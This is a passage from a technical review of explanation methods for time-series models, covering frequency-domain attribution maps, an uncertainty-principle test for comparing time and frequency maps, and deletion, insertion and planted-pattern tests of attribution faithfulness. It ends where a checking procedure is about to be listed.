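The 52% may be weak evidence about the quality of the time maps. Seven of the eight time-domain methods other than LIME scored 51% or 52%, as would happen if the test erased nearly the whole series and the network gave every flat series the same label. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that such tests cannot compare domains accurately, because setting a frequency to zero and setting a reading to zero create different artefacts. In their test on spoken digits, LRP's time maps did at least as well as its frequency maps. Adding the highest-scored inputs first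 gave an average score of 0.73 for time and 0.66 for frequency (higher is better), and removing them first gave 0.28 for both.

### What removing a frequency does to the series

Other methods find important frequencies by removing them, and each removal alters every time step. For example, a series of 1,000 readings that is zero except for one spike of height 1 contains every frequency equally. Removing one frequency lowers the spike by 0.002 and adds a ripple of the same size to the rest of the series.

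Removing many frequencies has a larger effect. Without the upper half of the frequencies, the spike is half as tall, the readings beside it rise from 0 to 0.32, and those three steps away fall to −0.11. A classifier sensitive to small ripples might respond to these. The ripples also appear before the spike, so in running prediction, removing frequencies from a whole recording would carry information about a later event into earlier readings.

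FreqRISE (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) works much like TimeREISE, but each random mask removes about half of the frequency components instead of blocks of readings. It needs no access to the network's internals, but explaining one spoken digit took 10,000 masks.

On a synthetic task like the one above, FreqRISE ranked the planted frequencies first every time. When the network was trained on noisy data, integrated gradients did so 52.4% of the time and LRP 63.8%. Both reached 99.1% when the training data had little noise, so FreqRISE's advantage depended on the noise.

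This task has 16 classes, one for each combination of the four waves, and only the waves that are present count as correct attributions. But to identify the class "5, 16 and 53 cycles", a network must also use the absence of the 32-cycle wave. A method that only removes frequencies cannot reveal this, because the missing wave is already at zero.

FreqRISE also assigns some importance to every frequency, which makes its maps hard to read. On the synthetic data, Brüsch and colleagues fixed this by setting the lowest 99.7% of scores to zero, which leaves about four of the 1,281 frequencies. Four is also the largest number of planted waves, so the threshold suits this dataset unusually well.

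The test on AudioMNIST removed the highest-scored inputs in steps, up to half of them, and averaged the model's probability for the true class (lower is better). The attribution maps over time came from RISE, the image method on which FreqRISE is based.

| Task | Map | Integrated gradients | LRP | RISE or FreqRISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Time | 0.121 | 0.144 | 0.207 |
| Digit | Frequency | 0.150 | 0.128 | 0.119 |
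| Digit | Time-frequency | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.076 |
| Speaker's sex | Time | 0.250 | 0.231 | 0.266 |
| Speaker's sex | Frequency | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.226 |
| Speaker's sex | Time-frequency | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.230 |

FreqRISE most clearly outperforms the other methods when it explains predictions of the spoken digit with a time-frequency map. This makes sense because a spoken digit is a sequence of sounds, while a speaker's pitch is fairly steady. For predictions of the speaker's sex, FreqRISE is only very slightly ahead with frequency maps, and integrated gradients does best with time-frequency maps.

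### Learning which bands matter

A Fourier transform of a one-second recording has components only at whole numbers of hertz. A rhythm at 10.5 Hz therefore spreads over many components, and no mask can remove it cleanly. FLEXtime, from Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, uses a *filter bank* instead, a set of filters that each let through one band of frequencies. If $h_l * x$ is the part of the series in band $l$, the masked series is

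$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l\,(h_l * x)$$

FLEXtime adjusts the weights $m_l$, which lie between 0 and 1, so that the classifier's prediction stays the same while the average weight falls towards a target of 5% or 10%. The filters used for spoken digits cover 501 of 8,000 time steps, so removing a band changes only readings within 250 steps of an event. The filters for sleep recordings cover 901 of 3,000 steps, so the change spreads over a much larger share of the recording.

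Brüsch and colleagues also built FreqMask, a version of Dynamask that masks Fourier components directly. They compared the methods by keeping only the 10% of frequencies with the highest scores and measuring the probability the network gave to the true class (higher is better):

| Method | Speaker's sex | Digit | Human activity | Epileptic seizures | ECG | Sleep stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
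| FLEXtime | 0.968 | 0.907 | 0.854 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 0.746 |
| FreqRISE | 0.970 | 0.858 | 0.836 | 0.933 | 0.862 | 0.638 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.970 | 0.604 | 0.814 | 0.937 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| FreqMask | 0.795 | 0.557 | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.619 |
| Random frequencies | 0.606 | 0.207 | 0.245 | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.289 |

FLEXtime is at or near the top on every task, but the test favours it. The test measures how well a few frequencies preserve the prediction, and FLEXtime searches for a few bands that do this. Brüsch and colleagues also chose FLEXtime's number of filters, filter length and sparsity target based on how they scored on this measure. The seizure and ECG columns are weak evidence for any method, because even random frequencies score above 0.8.

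A check on one example, a spoken "six", is more convincing. FLEXtime highlighted high frequencies that the other methods largely missed. When Brüsch and colleagues kept only those frequencies, the network still recognised the digit. Those frequencies were therefore enough for the prediction, although the network may also have used lower ones.

A map over frequencies leaves out timing, which matters in sleep recordings. Stage N2 sleep has two typical signs. *Sleep spindles* are bursts of waves at 12–14 Hz, and FLEXtime's average map for N2 has a clear peak in that range. *K-complexes* are single large waves characterized mainly by occurring at a particular moment, which a frequency map cannot show.

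### Learnable masks over time and frequency

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) introduces XACT, which extends FLEXtime to maps over both time and frequency. XACT learns a mask over the coefficients of a short-time Fourier transform or a *wavelet transform*, which uses short waves to analyse high frequencies and long waves for low ones. It rewards masks that preserve the prediction and penalises masks that are large or rough across time or frequency. An optional penalty discourages giving credit where the signal is weak.

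The optional penalty makes maps tidier but can make them less faithful. It applies wherever a coefficient is below 1% of the largest one. If the ECG classifier from earlier relied on the faint hum of one hospital's machine, the penalty could shift attribution away from it.

Frehr and colleagues tested XACT on synthetic telephone tones. Each key produces two tones at once. They placed these in one of ten time frames and added as many as four distracting tones elsewhere. The two highest-scored cells were correct 97.0% of the time for XACT, 93.3% for FreqRISE and 83.6% for LRP. On a measure that uses the whole ranking, XACT and FreqRISE scored almost the same, at 0.970 and 0.969.

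XACT did less well on real data. The test added the highest-scored coefficients first and measured the average true-class probability. On short-time Fourier maps of sleep recordings, this was 0.923 for FreqRISE, 0.755 for LRP and 0.717 for XACT. On AudioMNIST, it was 0.950 for FreqRISE, 0.934 for LRP and 0.916 for XACT. XACT was best on both datasets when the test added only the top 1% of coefficients, so it may be useful for very short explanations.

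FreqRISE's result on sleep data is suspiciously good. The network gave the true class an average probability of 0.95 when it had only part of each recording, but it classified only 80% of whole recordings correctly. FreqRISE must therefore have left out evidence for other classes, including in recordings that the network got wrong. Its maps identify what would make the network most confident in the true class, which can differ from what the network used to classify the whole recording.

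### A forecaster with frequencies built in

*FreqLens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids masking by building a forecaster that adds up separate contributions from eight learned frequencies. These contributions are exact Shapley values because each term in a sum adds the same amount in any order. The guarantee covers only part of the forecast, because a second path adds its own prediction from the raw series, and nothing stops that path from using the same frequencies.

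The claim that FreqLens discovers real cycles is also open to question. On hourly traffic data, all five training runs found a period of about 24.6 hours, which the paper presents as discovering the daily cycle. But training starts with 32 frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between periods of 2 and 96 hours. Neighbouring starting periods are about 13% apart, and one is already about 24.3 hours. On weather data, the "weekly" cycle is close to 160 hours, the longest period the design allows.

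### The uncertainty-principle test

Time and frequency maps of the same prediction sometimes seem to highlight different evidence. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, propose a test for whether they do. It is based on the uncertainty principle, which limits how concentrated a series and its Fourier transform can both be. For example, a single spike in time contains every frequency.

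Suppose a series has $N$ readings, and scale each map so that its squared scores add up to 1. Choose the $N_t$ largest scores in the time map and the $N_f$ largest in the frequency map. Let $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon_f$ be the square roots of what the remaining squared scores add up to. If the two maps were Fourier transforms of each other, then whenever $\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_f$ is less than 1,

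$$N_t N_f \ge N\big(1 - (\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_f)\big)^2$$

For example, in a series of 500 readings, ten time steps might hold 99% of the squared total in the time map, and four frequencies might hold 99% in the frequency map. Both $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon_f$ are then $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. The left side of the bound is $10 \times 4 = 40$ and the right side is $500 \times 0.8^2 = 320$, so the maps violate it. With ten time steps, the frequency map would have to spread over at least 32 frequencies to satisfy the bound.

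Rezaei and colleagues compute the two maps separately, using the wrapper for the frequency map, and try every combination of $N_t$ and $N_f$. They argue that a violation is sufficient to show that the maps highlight different features, and that users should then see both. The table gives the percentage of explanations that violated the bound for one type of network, a ResNet:

| Dataset | DeepLIFT | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Gradient saliency | LIME |
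|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand (forecast) | 89 | 77 | 95 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Road traffic (forecast) | 88 | 51 | 58 | 40 | 0 | 91 |
| Share price (forecast) | 100 | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Air temperature (forecast) | 46 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| ECG (classification) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Engine noise (classification) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Violations were common in forecasting, but in classification they were rare except with LIME. They also depended on the network. On the share-price data, a fully connected network had violations only with LIME.

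LIME's rates, between 64% and 100% on every dataset and network, are an artefact of how the tested version selects inputs. It selects only a few in either domain, so both of its maps are concentrated even if the evidence is not. Rezaei and colleagues recommend combining many runs, since each run selects a different part of a widespread pattern. In their example, combining 100 runs removed the violation. LIME's sparse maps were also often unfaithful in the earlier tests by Rezaei and Liu. On AudioMNIST, removing the inputs that its time maps highlighted never changed a ResNet's prediction.

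Rezaei and colleagues also used synthetic series with a short pattern, a dominant rhythm or both. If violations indicate the use of two features, they should occur mainly in series with both. On the ResNet, DeepLIFT's maps violated the bound in 76% of such series in one class but 0% in the other. On another network, InceptionTime, they violated it in 42% and 44% of series with only the short pattern. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the network's response to a distracting rhythm. They do not count these cases as false positives, because they hold that a violation always means the two maps highlight different features, regardless of which features the series were designed to contain.

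### Two concentrated maps of a single value

This inference fails for a simple model. Let the input be a cosine with 5 cycles in 100 readings, $x_n = \cos(2\pi \cdot 5n/100)$, and let the model output the first reading, which is at a peak, so $f(x) = x_0 = 1$. The other 99 readings have no effect on the output.

Gradient times input gives $x_0$ a score of 1 and every other reading a score of 0, so $N_t = 1$. For the frequency map, the inverse transform gives

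$$x_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} \sum_{k=0}^{99} z_k$$

The cosine has only two nonzero components, $z_5$ and its mirror image $z_{95}$, and both equal 5. Each contributes $5/10 = 0.5$ to the output, so $N_f = 2$. Nothing lies outside the chosen entries, so the bound requires $N_t N_f$ to be at least 100, but the product is 2.

This is a clear violation, even though the model uses only one value. The time map identifies the reading the model uses, and the frequency map identifies the wave that gave this reading its value. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a replacement value of zero give the same two maps because the model is linear.

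Plain gradients behave differently because of the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N} \sum_n \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\, e^{2\pi i k n/N}$$

The right side is a Fourier transform of the time-domain gradients with the sign of the exponent reversed, which does not affect the sizes of its values. The two gradient maps are therefore a Fourier pair for any differentiable model, so they always satisfy the bound. In the example, the gradient is 1 at one time step and has size 0.1 at all 100 frequencies, so $N_t N_f = 100$, the minimum the bound allows.

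This explains the column of zeros for gradient saliency. Rezaei and colleagues suspected the cause was its lack of a replacement value, which is nearly right. Methods with a replacement value of zero multiply each gradient by the input, reading by reading in one map and frequency by frequency in the other. The two products are generally no longer a Fourier pair, so the bound need not hold even when both maps are faithful.

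One of the paper's examples has this ambiguity. In a forecast of pedestrian numbers, the time map highlights the last reading and the frequency map highlights one frequency. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the model uses both. But a model that only copied the last reading could produce the same maps if that reading fell near the peak of a daily cycle. Reliance on the last reading may also be one reason violations are so common in forecasting.

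A violation does show that neither map is the Fourier transform of the other, so a user who sees only one is missing information. Presenting both is most useful when a model might combine a brief event with a rhythm. Suppose a second model adds the height of a spike to the strength of a cosine, and each contributes 1 to an output of 2. The time map highlights the spike but spreads the cosine's credit over many time steps, while the frequency map highlights the cosine but spreads the spike's credit over many frequencies.

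The maps of the two models look alike, but changing the input can distinguish the models. If every reading except the highlighted one becomes zero, the first model's output stays at 1, while the second's falls from 2 to 1 because the input no longer contains the rhythm. Removing the highlighted frequency would not distinguish them, since it lowers both outputs by 1. For a real network, realistic replacement values would be safer than zeros.

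## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

The most common test of an attribution map is to change the input, which can also reveal whether a model depends on a single reading or on a rhythm. If the highest-scored readings are the ones the model used, removing them should change its output more than removing others would. Researchers can run this *deletion test* on any model and recording because it does not require knowing the right answer. However, they have to choose how to remove readings, and the result can depend on that choice as much as on the map.

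### The deletion test

For one series and one map, the test works as follows:

1. Record the model's output for the class it predicts.
2. Rank the readings by attribution score.
3. Replace the highest-ranked readings a few at a time and record the output after each step.
4. Do the same in random order, or starting with the lowest-ranked readings.
5. Average the gap between the two curves.

Suppose a model's output of 0.8 comes from two of ten readings, which contribute 0.4 each, and the readings are replaced with zero one at a time. With a perfect ranking, the output falls to 0.4 and then to 0, so it averages 0.04 over the ten steps. The average is 0.36 for random orders and 0.68 for the reverse order, which are 0.32 and 0.64 higher than for the perfect ranking.

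An *insertion test* starts with every reading replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a good map recovers the original output quickly. Insertion and deletion tests can favour different maps. If either of two abnormal heartbeats is enough for a prediction, a map that highlights only one does well on insertion but badly on deletion.

The comparison in step 4 matters because some removal rules disrupt a model wherever they are applied. If replacing any reading in the example sent the output to 0, even the worst map would average 0, which looks better than the perfect map's 0.04. Šimić, Sabol and Veas proposed a measure called Perturbation Effect Size in 2022 to deal with this problem. According to Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, it compares the effects of removing high-ranked and low-ranked readings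 and gives early steps the most weight. Baer and colleagues use a simpler version, the *degradation score*:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i^{\text{low}} - p_i^{\text{high}}\right)$$

Here $p_i^{\text{low}}$ is the predicted class's probability after $i$ steps of removing readings from the lowest-ranked up, and $p_i^{\text{high}}$ is its probability after $i$ steps of removing them from the highest-ranked down. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a map that ranks readings no better than chance scores about 0.

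Many studies measure the fall in accuracy instead. Jang and colleagues object that this tests the data as well as the model. If a model relies on a misleading correlation, removing the readings that carry it can raise accuracy, which makes a correct attribution map look wrong.

### What the removal rule adds

The output may fall because the altered series is unlike anything in the training data, not because the evidence the model used has been removed. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) describes two ways to avoid this problem. One is to retrain the model on altered series, but the test then evaluates the new model instead of the one that needs explaining. The other is to corrupt random parts of the training series from the start, as Turbé and colleagues did. This allows the original model to be tested, but it doesn't work for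 a model that has already been trained without such corruption.

The choice of replacement values also changes the results. Baer and colleagues applied six rules for replacing removed values to two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four public datasets. Zeros and local averages often gave the highest degradation scores, but random noise scored relatively well for InceptionTime on two of the datasets. GRAIL's results suggest that a high score may mean only that the replacement rule resembles the one the attribution method uses.

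Some series keep their predicted label under every replacement rule. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) compared 16 rules by counting how many predicted labels each one changed. Baer and colleagues report that on most datasets, no rule changed more than about 60% of the labels. The maps for the remaining series might be wrong, but the unreplaced values might also have been enough to support the same prediction, or the replacement values might themselves have supported it.

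The size of each removed piece matters too. Suppose a network's first step replaces each reading with the median of the five readings around it, and the evidence is a raised stretch of 50 readings. Zeroing two readings in every five removes 20 of the 50 without changing the medians inside the stretch, whereas zeroing 20 consecutive readings sets 20 medians to zero. A network trained on noisy recordings may learn to ignore isolated outliers in much the same way. A test that removes single readings would then score smooth maps, whose top readings are next to each other, above jagged maps that might be just as accurate.

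### Results that differ by class

A classifier might label a heartbeat abnormal if it finds a certain spike and normal otherwise. Zeroing the spike in an abnormal beat changes the prediction, so a map that correctly highlights the spike gets a high degradation score. Zeroing any part of a normal beat leaves the prediction unchanged, because the classifier treats flat stretches as normal, so no map of a normal beat can score above 0.

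Averages hide this. If the scores are 1 for abnormal beats and 0 for normal ones, the average is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.9 on a set where 90% of the beats are abnormal. Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. For two classes, it is half the difference between their average scores:

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \alpha \cdot \tfrac12\left|\overline{\text{DS}}_1 - \overline{\text{DS}}_0\right|$$

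With $\alpha = 1$, the balanced test set gets $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$.

Baer and colleagues looked for such differences by explaining up to 300 test series per class with five attribution methods. They removed up to half of each series in steps of 2%, replacing the removed values using the six rules and constants from −2 to 2. Class differences appeared across datasets, networks, attribution methods and removal rules, and the rules with the best average scores often had the largest differences. Baer and colleagues suggest that networks learn to associate particular replacement values with particular classes. The penalty highlights the problem, but it cannot show whether the maps or the test itself is worse for one class.

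In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid one pattern at a random position in each series of 150 noisy readings, so they knew which readings an attribution should highlight. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. In four datasets it was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. They graded each map with the degradation score and with the area under the precision–recall curve for finding the pattern, which they rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

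The two grades were usually higher for opposite classes. Maps located the pattern better in class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 on six of them. For individual series, the rank correlation between the two grades ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the dataset and class.

These figures average over two networks, which sometimes behaved in opposite ways. The table shows integrated gradients on two of the datasets where the pattern differs in strength, with zeros as replacements:

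| Pattern and network | Finding the pattern, weak class | Finding the pattern, strong class | Degradation score, weak class | Degradation score, strong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, ResNet | 0.074 | 0.278 | 0.446 | 0.051 |
| Trend, InceptionTime | 0.451 | 0.588 | −0.011 | 0.718 |
| Sine, ResNet | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| Sine, InceptionTime | 0.256 | 0.645 | 0.537 | 0.415 |

On the trend data, the degradation score favours the weak class for ResNet and the strong class for InceptionTime. ResNet may assign damaged series to the strong class and InceptionTime may assign them to the weak one, much as the heartbeat classifier assigns flat stretches to "normal". That would explain the difference, and it could be checked quickly by feeding each network a series made entirely of replacement values.

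### Effects that cancel

Removing several readings at once can hide large effects. Suppose one reading contributes +0.5 to a class's probability and another contributes −0.5. Removing both changes the output by 0, while removing two minor readings that contribute +0.1 each changes it by 0.2. A deletion test that measures only the final output would give a higher score to the map that ranks the minor readings first.

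Jang and colleagues propose *Cumulative Prediction Difference* (CPD), which removes readings one at a time and adds up the size of every change:

$$\text{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1$$

$F$ gives the probabilities of all the classes, and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked readings, where the ranking ignores the signs of the scores. In the example, the probability moves by 0.5 and then back by 0.5, for a total of 1, while the changes from the minor readings still total 0.2. With two classes, the formula doubles both totals because each change appears in both probabilities.

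*Cumulative Prediction Preservation* (CPP) does the same starting with the lowest-ranked readings:

$$\text{CPP}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow}) \big\|_1$$

A low CPP is better, because removing readings that the map calls unimportant should change little.

Changing the measure reversed the ranking of methods on the MIMIC-III model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The middle column shows the share of predictions that stayed the same after the test removed the top 10% of readings at once. CPD covers the top 50 readings.

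| Method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | CPD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| ExtrMask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |

The two rows for integrated gradients come from the same maps. The unsigned version ranks readings by the size of their scores. The signed version puts the most positive scores first, so the removals push the output in one direction. As a result, the signed version has the best result in the middle column and a lower CPD. Jang and colleagues conclude that earlier comparisons underrated integrated gradients and favoured methods whose top readings all push the same way.

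ExtrMask and ContraLSP also did poorly on CPP, so readings they ranked as unimportant affected the predictions. Jang and colleagues suggest that the two methods assign almost no attribution to evidence against the predicted class.

### What CPD may reward

Jang and colleagues warn that removing readings in an order that alternates between positive and negative effects can inflate CPD. For example, suppose a model adds up four contributions of +2, +2, −2 and −2 and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function. The sum is 0, so the probability is 0.5. Removing the readings in alternating order, starting with a positive one, moves the probability between 0.5 and 0.12 four times, a total movement of 1.52. Removing both positive readings first moves it from 0.5 to 0.12 to 0.02 and then back to 0.5, a total of 0.96. All four scores have the same size, so either order is consistent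 with the map. Jang and colleagues say that methods should not use signs to order the readings, but ties and near-ties could still produce an alternating order by chance.

Erratic responses also raise CPD. If each of 50 replacements moved the risk of death up or down by 0.002, CPD would reach $50 \times 2 \times 0.002 = 0.2$, about the same as ExtrMask's score, even if the risk ended where it began. Some of this movement could come from the artificial jumps that the replacements create.

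Another concern is that TIMING, integrated gradients and the main version of the test all use zero as the replacement value. When Jang and colleagues replaced 10% of the readings with zeros, TIMING scored 0.597, integrated gradients 0.549 and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, 0.522. When they used averages instead, the scores were 0.250, 0.243 and 0.250, so TIMING's lead over GradientSHAP disappeared. On some other datasets, TIMING kept a clear lead with both zeros and averages. On one of boiler sensor readings, for example, it scored 1.259 with averages, against 0.759 for integrated gradients.

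Occlusion's CPD over 50 readings was only 0.016, which is puzzling. Occlusion with zeros ranks first the reading that changes the output most when set to zero, and the test also sets readings to zero, so the method should do well at least on the early steps. Jang and colleagues describe occlusion as using either zeros or random noise, so the version they tested may have used noise.

Because CPD ignores signs, reversing every sign in a map would not change its CPD. Pandey and colleagues test the signs separately by removing the time steps with the strongest attributions against the predicted class, which should raise the class's score before conversion to a probability. On sleep recordings, removing the top 2% raised this score by 0.26 for their own method, TimeSliver, and by 0.16 for integrated gradients. On animal sounds, the score did not rise for any method, perhaps because most of those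 recordings contained little evidence against the predicted class.

### Planting the answer in the data

Instead of removing readings, researchers can build data in which they know where the evidence is, as Ismail and colleagues did in 2020. Each group used to write its own code for this. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, provides a shared software package. It builds each series as

$$x = n + f$$

where $n$ is a background such as noise or a random walk, and $f$ is a pattern that differs between the classes and is zero outside a chosen window. The package records the window as the expected answer. In a series with several channels, it can put different patterns in different channels or line them up in time.

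The package offers several ways to compare a map with the window, and they can give different results. Suppose the pattern is a raised level lasting 30 of 100 steps, and the network uses only the first and last readings of that pattern. A faithful map gives all the credit to those two readings. It passes the *pointing game*, which checks only whether the highest score is inside the window. Its *relevance mass accuracy*, the share of all credit inside the window, is 100%. *Relevance rank accuracy* is the share of the top 30 readings that lie in the window. The other 98 readings tie at zero, and 28 of them fill the rest of the top 30. If the ties break at random, about 10 of the 30 will be in the window, for a score of about 33%.

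Planting a pattern in the data also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. The usual argument is that an accurate model must use the pattern if it is the only difference between the classes, but Baer warns that this fails when the data contain an accidental clue to the class.

The 2025 experiments with hidden patterns may contain an unintended clue to the class. Baer and colleagues standardised the series before training, apparently one at a time. The sine wave covers 40% of each series and raises the variance from 1 to 1.2 in the weak class and to 1.8 in the strong class. Dividing each series by its standard deviation then reduces the standard deviation of the background noise from 1 to 0.91 in the weak class and to 0.75 in the strong class. A network could use this difference to help tell the classes apart without using the sine wave. If it did, a faithful map would assign importance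 to the background, and the test would count that as an error.

Evidence can also lie outside the window by design. When the pattern lasts 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other, the best evidence for the short class may be the plain noise where a longer pattern would have continued. This could be one reason maps matched the window less well for the short class on three of the four datasets of this kind.

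### Expected answers from the model's behaviour

A September 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues does not assume that the model uses the planted evidence. They start with computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and feet. They trace the bird's outline and record each point's distance from the centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps. To measure a part's importance by occlusion, they remove it from the drawing, trace the new outline and measure the change in the model's output. The altered series is therefore the outline of a complete drawing, with no patch of zeros or noise. The expected answer also remains valid if the model is inaccurate, which matters here because the classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was only 0.63.

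They graded five methods by how much each map overlapped with the expected one (1 is perfect) and by how well it separated important steps from random ones (0.5 is chance):

| Method | Overlap | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| TSHAP, sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

No method came close to the expected answer. KernelSHAP had to score every time step separately, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say its results may also have been worse because they used a small set of background data to save time.

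However, the expected answer, like occlusion, misses the importance of parts that can substitute for each other. If the beak and the wings each suffice to identify a bird, both get an importance of 0, and a map that gave credit to either would score lower. Removing a part can also shorten the outline and shift everything after it to earlier time steps, even though the researchers keep the same centre point. Some of the measured importance may therefore come from the shift.

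### When the tests disagree

Pandey and colleagues used both kinds of test in their evaluation of TimeSliver, a classifier designed to produce its own attribution scores. TimeSliver cuts a series into overlapping segments and describes each one in two ways. A small convolutional network computes learned features $Q_{kj}$ for segment $k$, and a simple count gives $Z_{ki}$, the share of its readings that fall in value range $i$. The model multiplies the two and adds up the segments:

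$$P_{ij} = \sum_k Z_{ki}\, Q_{kj}$$

A linear layer then turns $P$ into class scores. If $g_{ij}$ is the weight of $P_{ij}$ for the predicted class, segment $k$ contributes exactly $\sum_{ij} g_{ij} Z_{ki} Q_{kj}$ to the score. TimeSliver instead reports a sum in which it first divides the segments' contributions for each $i$ and $j$ by the largest one. Tiny contributions therefore influence the map as much as large ones if their weights are equal. Pandey and colleagues do this to prevent large but irrelevant readings from dominating the map. But the model uses the sizes of these products, so the exact contributions would be more faithful.

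On four synthetic datasets, they measured how well each method found the planted patterns. On three real ones, they kept the highest-ranked time steps, set the rest to zero, trained new networks on the result and recorded their accuracy. They repeated this, keeping more of the series each time. The table shows the average area under the precision–recall curve for the synthetic data and the average accuracy in percent for the real data.

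| Method | Planted patterns | Sleep recordings | Engine noise (FordA) | Animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 0.96 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 74.3 |
| TimeX++ | 0.79 | 74.1 | 87.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 | 80.4 | 93.1 | 63.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 83.2 | 93.7 | 63.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.26 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.3 |
| Random | 0.22 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 67.9 |

TimeSliver ranked first in every column, but the order of the other methods varied. Integrated gradients did much worse than TimeX++ on planted patterns, much better on sleep recordings and engine noise, and worse than random on animal sounds.

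TimeSliver's large lead on planted patterns is also hard to interpret because the methods did not all explain the same model. TimeSliver explained its own predictions, while most of the others explained a convolutional network. If that network relied on only part of each pattern, a faithful attribution for it would score lower than an attribution for a model that used the whole pattern.

The results on real data are only indirect evidence about the original model, because they come from newly trained networks. The positions of the zeros may also reveal the class. The map is based on the whole recording and explains the class the original model predicted, so the positions of the remaining readings can differ systematically between classes. A new network could learn to predict the class from these positions. This would explain why accuracy on sleep recordings fell sharply when the test restored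 the last time steps and no zeros were left. Pandey and colleagues instead attribute the drop to time steps that mislead the model.

Jang and colleagues found a similar disagreement without retraining. On the synthetic Switch-Feature data, ExtrMask identified the planted evidence better than TIMING, with a precision of 0.978 against 0.926 and a recall of 0.745 against 0.434. But TIMING scored higher on CPD, at 0.208 against 0.174. Mask methods produce nearly binary scores, which partly explains the recall figures, as it did for Dynamask. On the State data, ExtrMask did poorly on both tests.

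When the tests disagree, CPD and the degradation score give more direct evidence of faithfulness because they use the model being explained. A planted pattern is more useful for catching large errors, provided that the model depends on it.

### A test on real sales forecasts

Most of these tests concern classifiers. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) applies deletion and insertion to a forecaster trained on 174,685 series of grocery sales, one for each product in each shop. The model predicts the next 16 days of sales from 90 days of sales and promotions.

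Kechyn picked 30 series at random and compared the map's ranking with random order. On average, the map beat random order by 0.217 on deletion and 0.271 on insertion. Both differences were statistically significant and remained so when Kechyn repeated the test with five random choices of background data for SHAP.

The results varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the differences are normally distributed, random order would beat the map on about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn acknowledges that the averages do not show that the method explains every series equally well.

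Random order is also a weak baseline for testing attributions on a forecaster. Recent sales usually matter most, so ranking the days from newest to oldest might beat random order without using any information about the model. The study does not include this comparison.

The deletion test may not cover the explanations the paper proposes. Kechyn explains a forecast by restoring named groups of inputs, such as the recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order and crediting each with the change in the forecast. These contributions add up exactly but depend on the order. If a forecast is the product of two inputs that both equal 1 and have replacement values of 0, whichever is restored second gets all the credit. The deletion test needs a score for each day, and these scores appear to come from a separate SHAP estimate. If so, the results support that estimate but don't test the group contributions.

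Kechyn also used the daily scores to see how much the model relied on promotions in 40 series that had both promotion and ordinary days. In the median series, the average score was almost the same on both kinds of day, with a ratio of 1.02. About a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2, which raised the mean ratio to 2.70.

Wei and colleagues found similar variation in classification. After they removed the top 15% of readings chosen by DeepSHAP on synthetic data, the model's score fell by an average of 0.66 on a normalised scale. It fell sharply in some series, where the top readings clustered on the burst of waves that identified the class, and barely moved in others, where the top readings were scattered across the whole series. A small drop doesn't always mean a bad map, because when a model is very confident about a series, its output may not change until more evidence is removed.

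They summarise the spread with two statistics, skewness (how lopsided the drops are) and kurtosis (how sharply they cluster). Kurtosis can mislead, since KernelSHAP scored well on it in some tests only because nearly all its drops clustered around zero. A plot of the drops for all the series makes such cases obvious.

### A checking procedure

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on an attribution method for a particular model could check it as follows:

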